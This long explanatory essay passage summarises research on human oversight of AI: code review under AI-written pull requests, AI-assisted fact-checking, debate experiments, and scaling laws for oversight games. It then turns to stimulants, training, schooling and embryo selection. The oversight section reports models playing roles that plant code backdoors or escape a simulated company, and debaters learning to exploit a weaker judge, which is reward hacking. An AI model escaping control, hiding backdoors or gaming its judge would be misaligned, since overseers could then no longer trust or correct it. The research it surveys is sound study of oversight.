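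By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025 (2.09 times as many), and the company attributed about 90% of all pull requests to AI. AI tools may not explain the whole increase. He and colleagues estimated a gain of about 1.46 times when they compared each developer's output with its earlier level and with that of coworkers in the same months.

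The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because more people were writing them, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Review changed a good deal, but the share of pull requests that developers merged did not:

| Share of pull requests | Start of the comparison | End |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
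| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

He and colleagues treat the merge rate as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly.

This is the closest real case to the company with ten reviewers in the pessimists' argument. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. At the rates in the table, the number reviewed by a person rose from 89 to about 211, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, so their capacity was less fixed than the pessimists assume, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Much of the extra reviewing was also superficial. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

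Flat merge and revert rates are only partly reassuring. The merge rate can stay flat because the code is as good as before or because reviewers have become more lenient. The revert rate is more informative because it depends on what happens after the merge, but developers revert only the faults they notice. Suppose 2% of changes have a serious defect and developers notice and revert half of those, for a revert rate of 1%. If defects doubled to 4% and developers noticed only a quarter, the revert rate would still be 1%.

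He and colleagues looked for other signs of trouble and found that after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks than to submit a new feature. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they can't rule out defects, outages or code that will be hard to maintain. The figures also fit a more hopeful explanation, that the AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to thoroughly examine a random sample of merged changes, or plant known faults and count how many survive review.

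Studies of public code suggest that the company isn't unusual, though the decline in review is uneven. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for those that did was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a small number of prolific people may account for it. For contributors who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30%. Their rate was already well below 80% at the start, so their low rate isn't entirely due to AI.

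*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Those from people with little stake in the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the opposite of what one would expect from a careful project.

People may have to work harder to review AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with code written by people. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, even after adjusting for size.

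*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but only a quarter used it to decide which changes deserved attention. Interviews from the same study suggest that people turn to AI because they have too much to review, but the results don't support the idea that AI eliminates the excess.

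### Which help misleads people

Help can make people worse at checking AI work, because they may follow it when it is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, measured this with 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. Participants used the web to decide whether each sentence was accurate. They came from Prolific, a site for paid studies, and were not selected for skill at checking facts.

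The 475 participants in the first round were individually right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among those who rated the same sentence was right 80.6% of the time, and an AI fact-checker built for the study was right 87.7% of the time.

People could still improve accuracy because the AI fact-checker's confidence helped indicate when it was likely to be right. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence as the share of valid runs that gave that verdict. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less, the AI fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of people was right 71.3% of the time. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI fact-checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Gaube and colleagues call it synergy when a person and an AI system together do better than either alone.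 It is the most demanding of their three forms of effective oversight. The other two are detecting errors and taking over when the system fails.

The AI fact-checker got about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrong, but only about 111 of those were among the 280 that people would check. The other 125 errors, more than half, were on sentences where its confidence was high, so under this arrangement no one would have checked them.

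In the next round, Jain and colleagues gave people different parts of the AI fact-checker's output and compared them with people who had no help. Each version had about 72 participants. On the same 280 difficult sentences, the results were:

| What people saw | When the AI verdict was right | When the AI verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results only | no clear change | no clear change |
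| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% correct | 64.0% correct (no clear change) |
| Verdict only | better | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | better | worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% correct | worse |
| All of these and confidence | 84% correct | worse |
| Two full arguments for opposite verdicts | no clear change | no clear change |

The fullest explanations helped most when the verdict was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so they produced no clear overall gain. Quoted evidence was the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It gave people something to reason from without telling them what to conclude. These results are evidence against trying to improve oversight simply by having AI systems explain themselves. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which studied people checking GPT-4's answers, also found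 it hard to help judges who could already see the output of a system they knew was usually right.

In a later round with evidence, the combined accuracy of people and AI reached 91.3%, the study's best result. But participants in that round may have had more practice than those in the first. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of participants again, unaided individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and people and AI together reached 90.3%. Practice may therefore explain much of the apparent benefit of evidence, although some of the improvement could also come from which participants chose to return.

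By that stage, quoted evidence no longer helped, and showing people the full output with verdicts and confidence made them significantly less accurate than they were with no help. Ordinary people remained useful in this study, but mostly because they got better at fact-checking. If an AI fact-checker improved faster than they did, there would be fewer sentences they could judge better than the AI.

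### Debates before human judges

Debate is supposed to help people judge claims they can't check alone. Experiments usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, whether or not it is right. The judge can question the adviser, but no one argues the other side.

In early experiments, judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read, while debaters could read it and quote from it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that judges were right 84% of the time when people debated and 74% when a human consultant advised them. Dishonest human consultants deceived them 40% of the time. When language models replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were about as accurate with debate (78%) as with consultancy (80%). The models of 2023 argued so poorly for wrong answers that judges could reject those answers without hearing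 an opponent. Debate helps more when the adviser is persuasive, so this result may not apply to later models.

Khan and colleagues found a larger effect in 2024, again using a text that only the debaters could read. Human judges who read debates between language models were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for judges who had only the question. Optimising the debaters for persuasiveness improved the judges' accuracy, as the theory of debate predicts. But hiding the text gives the debaters an artificial advantage over the judge. The same year, Kenton and colleagues tested weaker language models as judges and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had no such extra information.

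Later studies have asked whether debate can correct people who start out wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) studied people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19, analysing 448 debates and 448 consultancies about factual claims. Debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy in both groups, with the larger benefit for people with mainstream views. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% with a consultant and 9.9% with a debate.

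*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used much stronger debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and tested 507 people across five experiments. The topics were little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate with three short turns on each side, and chose again.

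| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Several judges voting after a debate, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement from debate is statistically significant, and the debaters had no hidden text to draw on. But the judges started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, because so many of them had been misinformed, and after the debate they were still wrong in 42% of cases. Debate corrected some false beliefs, but judgments with this error rate would be a poor basis for approving anything important.

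Carro and colleagues pooled the debate participants and kept only judgements with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Of these, 75% were correct, but they made up only 28% of all their judgements. An overseer could act on the confident judgements and send the rest to a better check, if one exists.

Discussion among the judges after the debate did not help. The vote probably did better because it combined independent opinions, whereas people in a discussion influence one another.

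The results for AI judges are a reason to be cautious about replacing people with them. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Panels of seven model judges did no better than panels of three. In panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. In panels of different models, they gave up wrong answers more often, which supports the earlier point that extra monitors help more when they don't make the same mistakes. However, the researchers had instructed some of these judges to hold false beliefs, and a model may follow an instruction more rigidly than a person would hold an opinion.

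*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) evaluates debate as a source of training rewards. The judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument. Carro and colleagues describe two other recent results. In one, training against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge, the same problem Wen and colleagues found with hurried freelancers as judges. In the other, debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

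These experiments suggest that hearing an opposing argument helps a person more than hearing only one persuasive adviser, particularly when the opponent knows something the person doesn't. It doesn't always help. In Jain and colleagues' study, opposing arguments made no difference, but each was limited to one turn, and the people reading them could search the web for themselves.

### When the overseer is less capable

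The studies so far describe a particular judge facing a particular system. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini", and rated the players with the Elo system used in chess. The Guard's chance of winning is:

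p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G is the Guard's rating in the game and E_H is the Houdini's. Equal ratings give 50%. A Guard 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

Each model also has a general rating, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once the model plays as well as anyone can. The slopes of these lines determine whether oversight gets easier or harder as both players improve. For example, if 100 points of general ability add 80 points to a Guard's rating but only 20 to a Houdini's, oversight gets easier.

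They also modelled the chain of trust described in the previous section, multiplying the chances of success at each step to get the chance for the whole chain. Suppose the final system is 400 general points above the first Guard, and that 100 points of general ability add 100 to either player's rating in the game. If the roles are evenly matched, a single 400-point step succeeds 9% of the time, while two 200-point steps succeed 24% of the time each and 6% of the time together. If the game favours Guards by 400 points, the single step succeeds 50% of the time, while the two smaller steps succeed 76% of the time each and 58% together. In this model, adding steps helps only if an overseer already has an advantage over a system of equal ability.

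For a general gap of 400 points, and with the best number of steps for each game, the estimates are:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

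The Guard's success rate is much higher in Debate than in the other games because a judge who picked a side at random would succeed half the time. The Guard's advantage over chance in Debate is less than two percentage points. In the other games, a random player almost never wins. The percentages are calculated from the fitted lines. Engels and colleagues measured single games between pairs of models and did not run a chain of overseers.

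The slopes are more mixed than the results in the table. In the main version of Debate, judges improved with general ability while debaters stayed about the same, so stronger judges kept an advantage. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the defender, because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

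These games only loosely resemble real oversight. The Houdinis misbehaved because researchers told them to, and an AI model decided whether the system in Wargames had escaped. Most real systems aren't trying to escape, and a developer can limit a system's permissions whether or not a monitor notices anything, so a 9.4% success rate doesn't mean that a real system would escape nine times in ten. On the other hand, the backdoors were often obvious to people, while a real attack could be spread over many files. No person played as a Guard, so the curves don't show how large a gap a human overseer could tolerate. The most useful lesson for system designers is to look for forms of oversight in which greater ability helps the overseer more than the system.

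### What overseeing does to the overseer

Few of these experiments looked at how checkers change over time, but people may do oversight work for years. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, writing about industrial plants, described an "irony of automation". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her point as being that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators' skills and awareness decline, which leaves them least prepared to step in when it matters most. If a chemical plant runs itself for eleven months, its operators get little practice before they face a fault that the automation couldn't handle.

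Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect. Agents often ask permission, and people who keep approving routine requests eventually stop paying close attention to them, which is called approval fatigue. Their position paper has no new data, and some of its evidence about agents comes from people's own descriptions of their work, such as one user's complaint about having to "babysit the outputs". The doubling of silent approvals at He and colleagues' company is consistent with approval fatigue, but those reviewers might also have been sensibly approving simple changes.

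Asking people to approve fewer of an AI agent's requests could help. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, one of them dangerous, and its user has the patience to examine 20 properly. If she picks them at random, she has a 10% chance of catching the dangerous one. If software automatically approves 180 harmless requests, such as reading a public web page, she can examine the other 20 and catch the dangerous one, provided the software has sorted them correctly. Mitchell and colleagues also want developers to add friction at important moments so that people stop and think, and employers to rotate overseers and reserve work for them that keeps up their skills.

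Some clinical evidence suggests that skills do fade. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, and differences between the two groups of patients may explain part of the drop. Still, the decline appeared within months, and it was in the ability doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

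Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model have less connectivity between brain regions. This evidence is less directly relevant to oversight, because a difference in brain activity during a task doesn't show that anyone has lost the ability to do it unaided.

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* that the loss is easy to miss because it has no visible effect while the AI works well. They say an overseer needs to be able to test an output, rebuild the reasoning behind it and recognise when to stop. Someone whose understanding falls below some minimum can still click "approve", but can't do any of these things when something unusual happens. This differs from automation bias, because someone may be properly sceptical of an AI system today and still lose the knowledge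 needed to prove it wrong next year. Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse suddenly once people fall below the minimum. That is plausible for a rare emergency, but they have not measured the minimum or shown that the decline is sudden.

Jain and colleagues' participants got better over time while making judgements themselves, often with no help, whereas the Polish doctors got worse after working with a tool that pointed things out to them. Two such different studies can't be conclusive, but they suggest that an overseer's skill depends a good deal on how much unaided work she still does. A company could test this cheaply by having reviewers check a random sample of work without AI each month and tracking how many known faults they find.

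Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that poor oversight could affect the systems themselves. Developers train them on human feedback, so if tired users approve whatever an agent proposes, their approvals may reward the next version for behaviour the users failed to notice.

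## How much drugs, training and genetics could raise intelligence, and how soon

The people in those experiments had ordinary abilities. Enhancement would make them better overseers only if some method works on healthy people and has a large enough effect soon enough to matter. Drugs and training are available now but raise intelligence only slightly. The genetic methods that might raise it a lot don't work yet, and anyone born with their help would need about two decades to grow up.

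### Stimulants

Some healthy students and employees take modafinil, methylphenidate (Ritalin) or amphetamines in the hope of thinking better. Doctors prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people excessively sleepy, and the other two for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Methylphenidate and amphetamines increase the activity of dopamine and noradrenaline, brain chemicals involved in motivation and wakefulness. How modafinil works is less clear.

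To combine studies that used different tests, researchers divide the difference between the drug and placebo groups by the standard deviation of the scores. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, did this for 47 studies of people who were not short of sleep:

| Drug | Overall effect, in standard deviations | Same effect on the IQ scale | Clearest gains |
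|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 0.12 | 1.8 points | updating memory (0.28) |
| Methylphenidate | 0.21 | 3.2 points | recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), inhibitory control (0.27) |
| Dextroamphetamine | none | none | none |

The IQ figures are only a rough guide to the size of the effects, because the studies tested abilities such as memory and attention rather than IQ. An effect of 0.21 means the average person on the drug does better than about 58% of people on a placebo. Other reviews also found small effects. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) puts modafinil's effect at 0.10, based on 19 trials. *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015), which covers 48 studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine, reports small but significant benefits.

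The effect of stimulants on sustained attention matters most for oversight, especially on long shifts, but much of the benefit may come from being more awake. *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) compared brain scans and school results from thousands of American children aged 8 to 11, including 337 who had taken a stimulant on the morning of the scan. Among children who slept too little, those on stimulants had better grades. Well-rested children without ADHD had no better grades or test scores on stimulants, although they reacted about a tenth of a second faster. The children were not randomly assigned to take the drugs, and adults may respond differently. Still, a stimulant would probably help an overseer on a night shift more than one who had slept well, and a better schedule might make the drug unnecessary.

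### More effort, worse search

Most of these studies used short, simple tests. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used the knapsack problem, which is closer to difficult everyday work. People see items with different weights and values, and have to choose the most valuable set that a bag can carry. Suppose the bag holds 10 kg, and there is one 6 kg item worth $60 and two 5 kg items worth $45 each. Someone who starts with the item worth most per kilogram takes the $60 one and has no room for another, although the other two are worth $90 together. An overseer has a similar problem when she has eight hours and a long list of actions to check, each with its own risk and checking time.

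Forty people aged 18 to 35 each took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, one per session, without knowing which. The sessions were at least a week apart, and in each one they attempted eight knapsack problems twice. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after taking the placebo. On methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine, they also moved items in and out of the knapsack more often.

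Despite the extra effort, the drugs made no clear difference to how often people found the best solution, which was about half the time overall. On the drugs, their bags were worth slightly less on average, and each move added less value. Bowman and colleagues attribute this to a less systematic search, because the first full bag people tried on the drugs had less in common with the best one.

People who made the most productive moves on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while those who had been below average tended to rise above it. That would be a problem for oversight, because employers would presumably give the hardest problems to their best reviewers. Employers also couldn't easily tell who would benefit, since scores on standard cognitive tests didn't predict how the drugs affected a person. But the trial was small and tested single doses at the high end of the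 clinical range, so regular users on lower doses might do better.

### Why brain training seldom transfers

Practising a memory game makes people better at that game, and psychologists study how far the improvement spreads to other tasks. In a 2-back task, for example, a person sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. Psychologists call it near transfer if practice also improves her score on a 3-back task, and far transfer if it raises her IQ.

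*Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) summarises a combined analysis of 14 meta-analyses, with 21,968 participants, covering working-memory exercises, video games, music, chess and games that involve physical exercise. Training improved performance on tasks similar to those practised (near transfer). The average gain on dissimilar tasks (far transfer) was 0.12 standard deviations, but it fell to 0.00 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results and counting only studies in which the control group also did an activity. People in a control group that does nothing have no reason to expect an improvement, so comparing them with trained participants partly measures a placebo effect.

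Many researchers in the field think that different training programmes have different effects, so an average of zero could hide one that works. Gobet and Sala answer that for far transfer, results vary between programmes no more than would be expected by chance. In a simulation they describe of 30 studies, averaging 40 participants each, chance alone produced correlations ranging from −0.10 to 0.56, although the true correlation was always 0.33.

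Skills, like chunks, are mostly specific to one subject. Learning thousands of chess positions does not make someone better prepared to read a safety report. Overseers would do better to practise overseeing, as the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study did.

### Schooling

Schooling has a much better record. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, analysed 42 data sets. Ritchie says in the Association for Psychological Science's *One Year of School Comes With an IQ Bump, Meta-Analysis Shows* that an extra year raised IQ scores by between 1 and 5 points. The size depended on the kind of study:

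| Comparison | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Children just old enough to start school and those just too young | 5.23 points |
| People who left school before and after the law required an extra year | 2.06 points |
| People with more and less higher education | 1.20 points |

The studies of schoolchildren are more trustworthy because a birthday or a change in the law determines who gets the extra year of school. Norway, for example, raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports that each extra year raised men's IQ at age 19 by about 3.7 points.

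Nobody assigns people to university in this way, so researchers compare adults who had similar scores as children. Suppose two ten-year-olds both score 110, but one had a good day and would usually score 105, while the other had a bad day and would usually score 115. The second child is more likely to go to university and would probably score higher as an adult anyway, so researchers would mistake that difference for an effect of university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues, 2024) corrected for such errors in data on British people born in 1970, which reduced the estimated gain to 0.4 points per year. The paper used a numeracy test to measure adult intelligence, so the figure is rough. At that rate, four years at university would add 1.6 points.

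The large gains therefore come from early schooling, and a child who starts school at five in 2027 won't be 22 until 2044. For adults, knowledge of the subject they study matters more than the IQ points they gain. A reviewer who studies molecular biology for two years may gain less than one IQ point, but she will understand biology papers she couldn't follow before.

### Why the easy methods add so little

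Benson-Tilsen offers a general explanation, which he calls Algernon's law. If evolution could have made a change to the human brain and didn't, the change probably didn't improve our ancestors' chances of leaving descendants. If intelligence was useful to them, any simple way to increase it must have had a drawback or been out of evolution's reach. This is a reason to be suspicious of a drug that merely increases one brain chemical.

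The law has exceptions. A brain that used more energy would have been dangerous in a famine, but the extra energy would matter little to someone with plenty of food. People can also select for a trait much more strongly than natural selection did. Genetic methods do this by finding existing variants that are more common in people with high test scores and combining more of them in one person.

### The best of ten embryos

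In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs in a laboratory and usually transfers one embryo to the womb. To choose it for intelligence, the clinic could compare the embryos' polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up many small genetic differences. Researchers first compare the genes of a large number of people with their test results, to estimate how much each variant goes with a higher or lower result. An embryo's score is then:

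score = Σ b_j x_j

where x_j is the number of copies of the j-th variant that the embryo has (0, 1 or 2) and b_j is the estimated effect of one copy.

The average gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score depends on how many embryos there are and how much their predicted IQs differ:

gain = E_n × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the embryos' predicted IQs, and E_n is how many standard deviations above average the best of n random draws from a bell curve is expected to be. E_n is 0.56 for two embryos and 1.54 for ten.

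The embryos are siblings, so they differ less than unrelated people do. Roughly half of the genetic variation in a population is between families and half is within them. If a score accounts for a share R² of the variation in IQ, then:

σ = 15 × √(R² ÷ 2)

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, considered an ideal score that captures the full effect of common variants, which they took to account for about half of the variation in IQ. This gives:

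σ = 15 × √0.25 = 7.5 points

gain = 1.54 × 7.5 = 11.5 points

Nobody has such a score. Benson-Tilsen cites one that accounts for more than 12% of the variation. At 12%:

σ = 15 × √0.06 = 3.7 points

gain = 1.54 × 3.7 = 5.7 points

This is still too optimistic, because polygenic scores predict less well within families than between them. Parents who have variants associated with high test results may also have more books at home, so a score based on the whole population gives the variants credit for the books. Siblings grow up with the same books whichever variants they inherit. The last column of the table assumes that a quarter of the score's apparent effect disappears for this reason, which is an illustrative figure:

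| Embryos | Ideal score | Score that accounts for 12% | Same score, a quarter weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.1 points | 1.6 points |
| 5 | 8.7 points | 4.3 points | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 5.7 points | 4.2 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 9.2 points | 6.9 points |

The gain from selection grows only slowly with the number of embryos, and many couples have fewer than ten that are fit to transfer. A better polygenic score would help more, but even an ideal one would add less than 12 IQ points with ten embryos.

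These are averages, and any one child could turn out very differently. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5 and selecting from ten embryos adds an average of 5.7 points, the selected child would still have about a one in three chance of scoring lower than a sibling from an embryo picked at random.

### What companies claim

In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues independently estimated that embryo selection would add about 2.5 IQ points, using the weaker genetic scores available then. In large families with grown children, they also found that the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest.

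Companies have advertised larger gains. In October 2024 The Guardian reported that Heliospect Genomics told prospective customers that choosing among ten embryos would add more than six IQ points on average. In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were openly selling IQ predictions for embryos, at prices from about $6,000 to $50,000. By the formula above, a gain of six points from ten embryos requires a score that accounts for 13.5% of the variation and works as well within families as between them. That is only a little above the 12% score, so Heliospect's claim is not absurd, but it is a company's prediction about its own product. Nobody can check it directly until enough of the children are old enough to take a reliable IQ test.

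Independent researchers are mostly sceptical of polygenic screening even for disease, its more common use. *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) modelled what parents could gain, and a commentary on it, *What's the use?* (Fletcher, Wu and Lu, 2021), concludes that the framework predicts few benefits. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a September 2026 study of breast cancer risk, found that the differences between a couple's embryos were usually modest, and does not support routine use of screening on its own. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* notes that clinics in some countries already offer it, but *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, says the technique is still experimental and most of the data come from modelling rather than clinical outcomes.

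A gain of four to six points would hardly change what a person can oversee. In *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022) studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that two years of schooling had a larger effect on their test results than the differences associated with a polygenic score for cognition. An employer could also apply the same formula to adults. The best of ten people chosen at random is expected to have an IQ about 23 points above average (1.54 × 15), and could start work right away. But hiring can only find people who already exist, and advocates of strong amplification want people more capable than any of them.

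### Repeated selection in the laboratory

Embryo selection could have larger effects over several generations, but each generation takes more than twenty years. A laboratory might avoid the wait by making eggs and sperm from stem cells, which can develop into many types of cell. Scientists would make embryos, select the best, grow new eggs and sperm from their cells and repeat the process, without anyone being born in between. Shulman and Bostrom thought this could amplify embryo selection enough to allow very large changes.

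Benson-Tilsen prefers a variant called iterated meiotic selection. Meiosis is the kind of cell division that shuffles a person's two sets of chromosomes and leaves a single set in each egg or sperm. Scientists would trigger it in cultured cells, keep the cells with the best scores, combine them in pairs and repeat. If someone develops a way to do this, he estimates that it could raise the polygenic score itself by more than ten standard deviations, for very roughly $100,000 and a few months' work. The effect on IQ is smaller because the score is an imperfect guide. With R² at 12%, each standard deviation of the score is worth at least a third of a standard deviation of IQ:

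10 × 1/3 × 15 = 50 points

By the same arithmetic, if the parents were of average intelligence, reaching his target of seven standard deviations above average would take 21 standard deviations of selection on the score, or a score that predicts intelligence much better.

The calculation assumes that the variants' effects keep adding up far beyond the range of anyone alive. The score is based on ordinary people, who have a mixture of favourable and unfavourable variants. Nobody knows whether a person with nearly all the favourable ones would be a genius, or would have health problems that don't appear in the usual mixtures. The scores are also weaker within families, and if a quarter of the effect disappeared for that reason, the 50 points would become about 37.

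The main practical obstacle, according to Benson-Tilsen, is getting the epigenetic marks right. These are chemical marks on DNA that help control which genes are active, and an embryo needs the right ones to develop into a healthy child. The body sets them while it makes eggs and sperm, but scientists don't fully understand how to do the same for a cell that has spent months in a dish. By 2025, researchers had bred mice from laboratory-grown eggs, but nobody had reported a human birth by this method.

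### Editing embryos and adult brains

Gene editing would change the variants directly instead of waiting for a lucky combination. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, targeting a single gene, to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. If each edit added a fifth of an IQ point on average (an invented figure), a gain of 50 points would take 250 edits. Editing tools can damage DNA, and the risk grows with every edit.

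Gene editing also requires knowing which variants cause the effect. Polygenic scores don't require this, because a variant can predict intelligence if it is usually inherited with a nearby causal variant. Selecting an embryo with the predictive variant therefore usually brings the causal one too, but editing only the predictive variant may have no effect.

Editing an adult's brain cells would avoid both the long wait and the problem of consent. But scientists would have to deliver the editing tools to a large share of the brain's billions of cells, and nobody has a good way to do so. Many of the genes involved are also active in childhood but no longer active in adults. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit is a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, but no experiment in people supports it.

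He also discusses signalling molecules that might restore a childlike ability to learn, and transplants of more than 100 million laboratory-grown neurons. The molecules might have unknown harmful effects, or come too late if the brain has permanently lost connections it had in childhood. The transplants would need risky surgery, and the new cells might not connect usefully with the old ones. His overview has a table of estimates for all these methods, but he says repeatedly that he made the numbers up, so they are not evidence for any of the methods.

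### Why he prefers strong methods

Benson-Tilsen prefers strong methods to weak ones, though weak ones should be easier to develop, partly because great ability is so rare. About one person in 30,000 has an IQ of 160 or more. He imagines that a tenth of the population uses a method that adds half a standard deviation (7.5 points). People with IQs of at least 160 would then become about seven times as common among the users, and about 1.6 times as common overall. If only one person in a hundred used a method that added three standard deviations (45 points), they would become about 50 times as common overall.

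He also doubts that weak methods are much easier to develop than strong ones. Most suggested methods, such as stimulants, improve alertness or make up for some impairment, and adding more of them soon stops helping. The hard part is finding out what raises general intelligence at all, and anyone who does that can probably strengthen the effect. Embryo selection, his example, is weak today, but it relies on the same knowledge as repeated selection, which could be strong.

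He admits that these arguments are not conclusive and that he would welcome a weak method that worked. The example also leaves out timing. A drug that added 7.5 points could help adults within a few years of its discovery, including the scientists working on stronger methods, while the benefits of a genetic method would arrive a generation later. For someone who expects highly capable AI in the 2030s, the drug's smaller gain may be worth more. The meta-analyses suggest no such drug exists yet.

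Funding for the strong methods is modest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round on human enhancement planned to award between $2 million and $4 million. That might pay for several laboratory studies, but it is far less than a new medical treatment usually costs to develop. Benson-Tilsen said he was looking for projects that addressed the main obstacles to large gains, including the epigenetics of reproduction. He expects more help from research with other aims, since parents who want to avoid disease in their children have reason to pay for much of the same technology.

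### A child born in 2028

Embryo selection as it exists now might raise the IQ of a child born in 2028 by about five points, and that child would turn 22 in 2050. Repeated selection isn't ready. If, optimistically, a clinic could offer it in 2035, the first children might be born in 2036 and turn 22 in 2058. Exceptional children might do useful research at 16, but others would need until their late twenties to learn the subject.

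Forecasts of AI progress differ by about as many years as these children need to grow up. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project expected an automated coder, an AI system that could do all the programming at an AI company, around 2028 to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in June that its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

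| Year | Born in 2028 (embryo selection) | Born in 2036 (repeated selection) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | age 2 | not born |
| 2040 | age 12 | age 4 |
| 2050 | age 22 | age 14 |
| 2060 | age 32 | age 24 |

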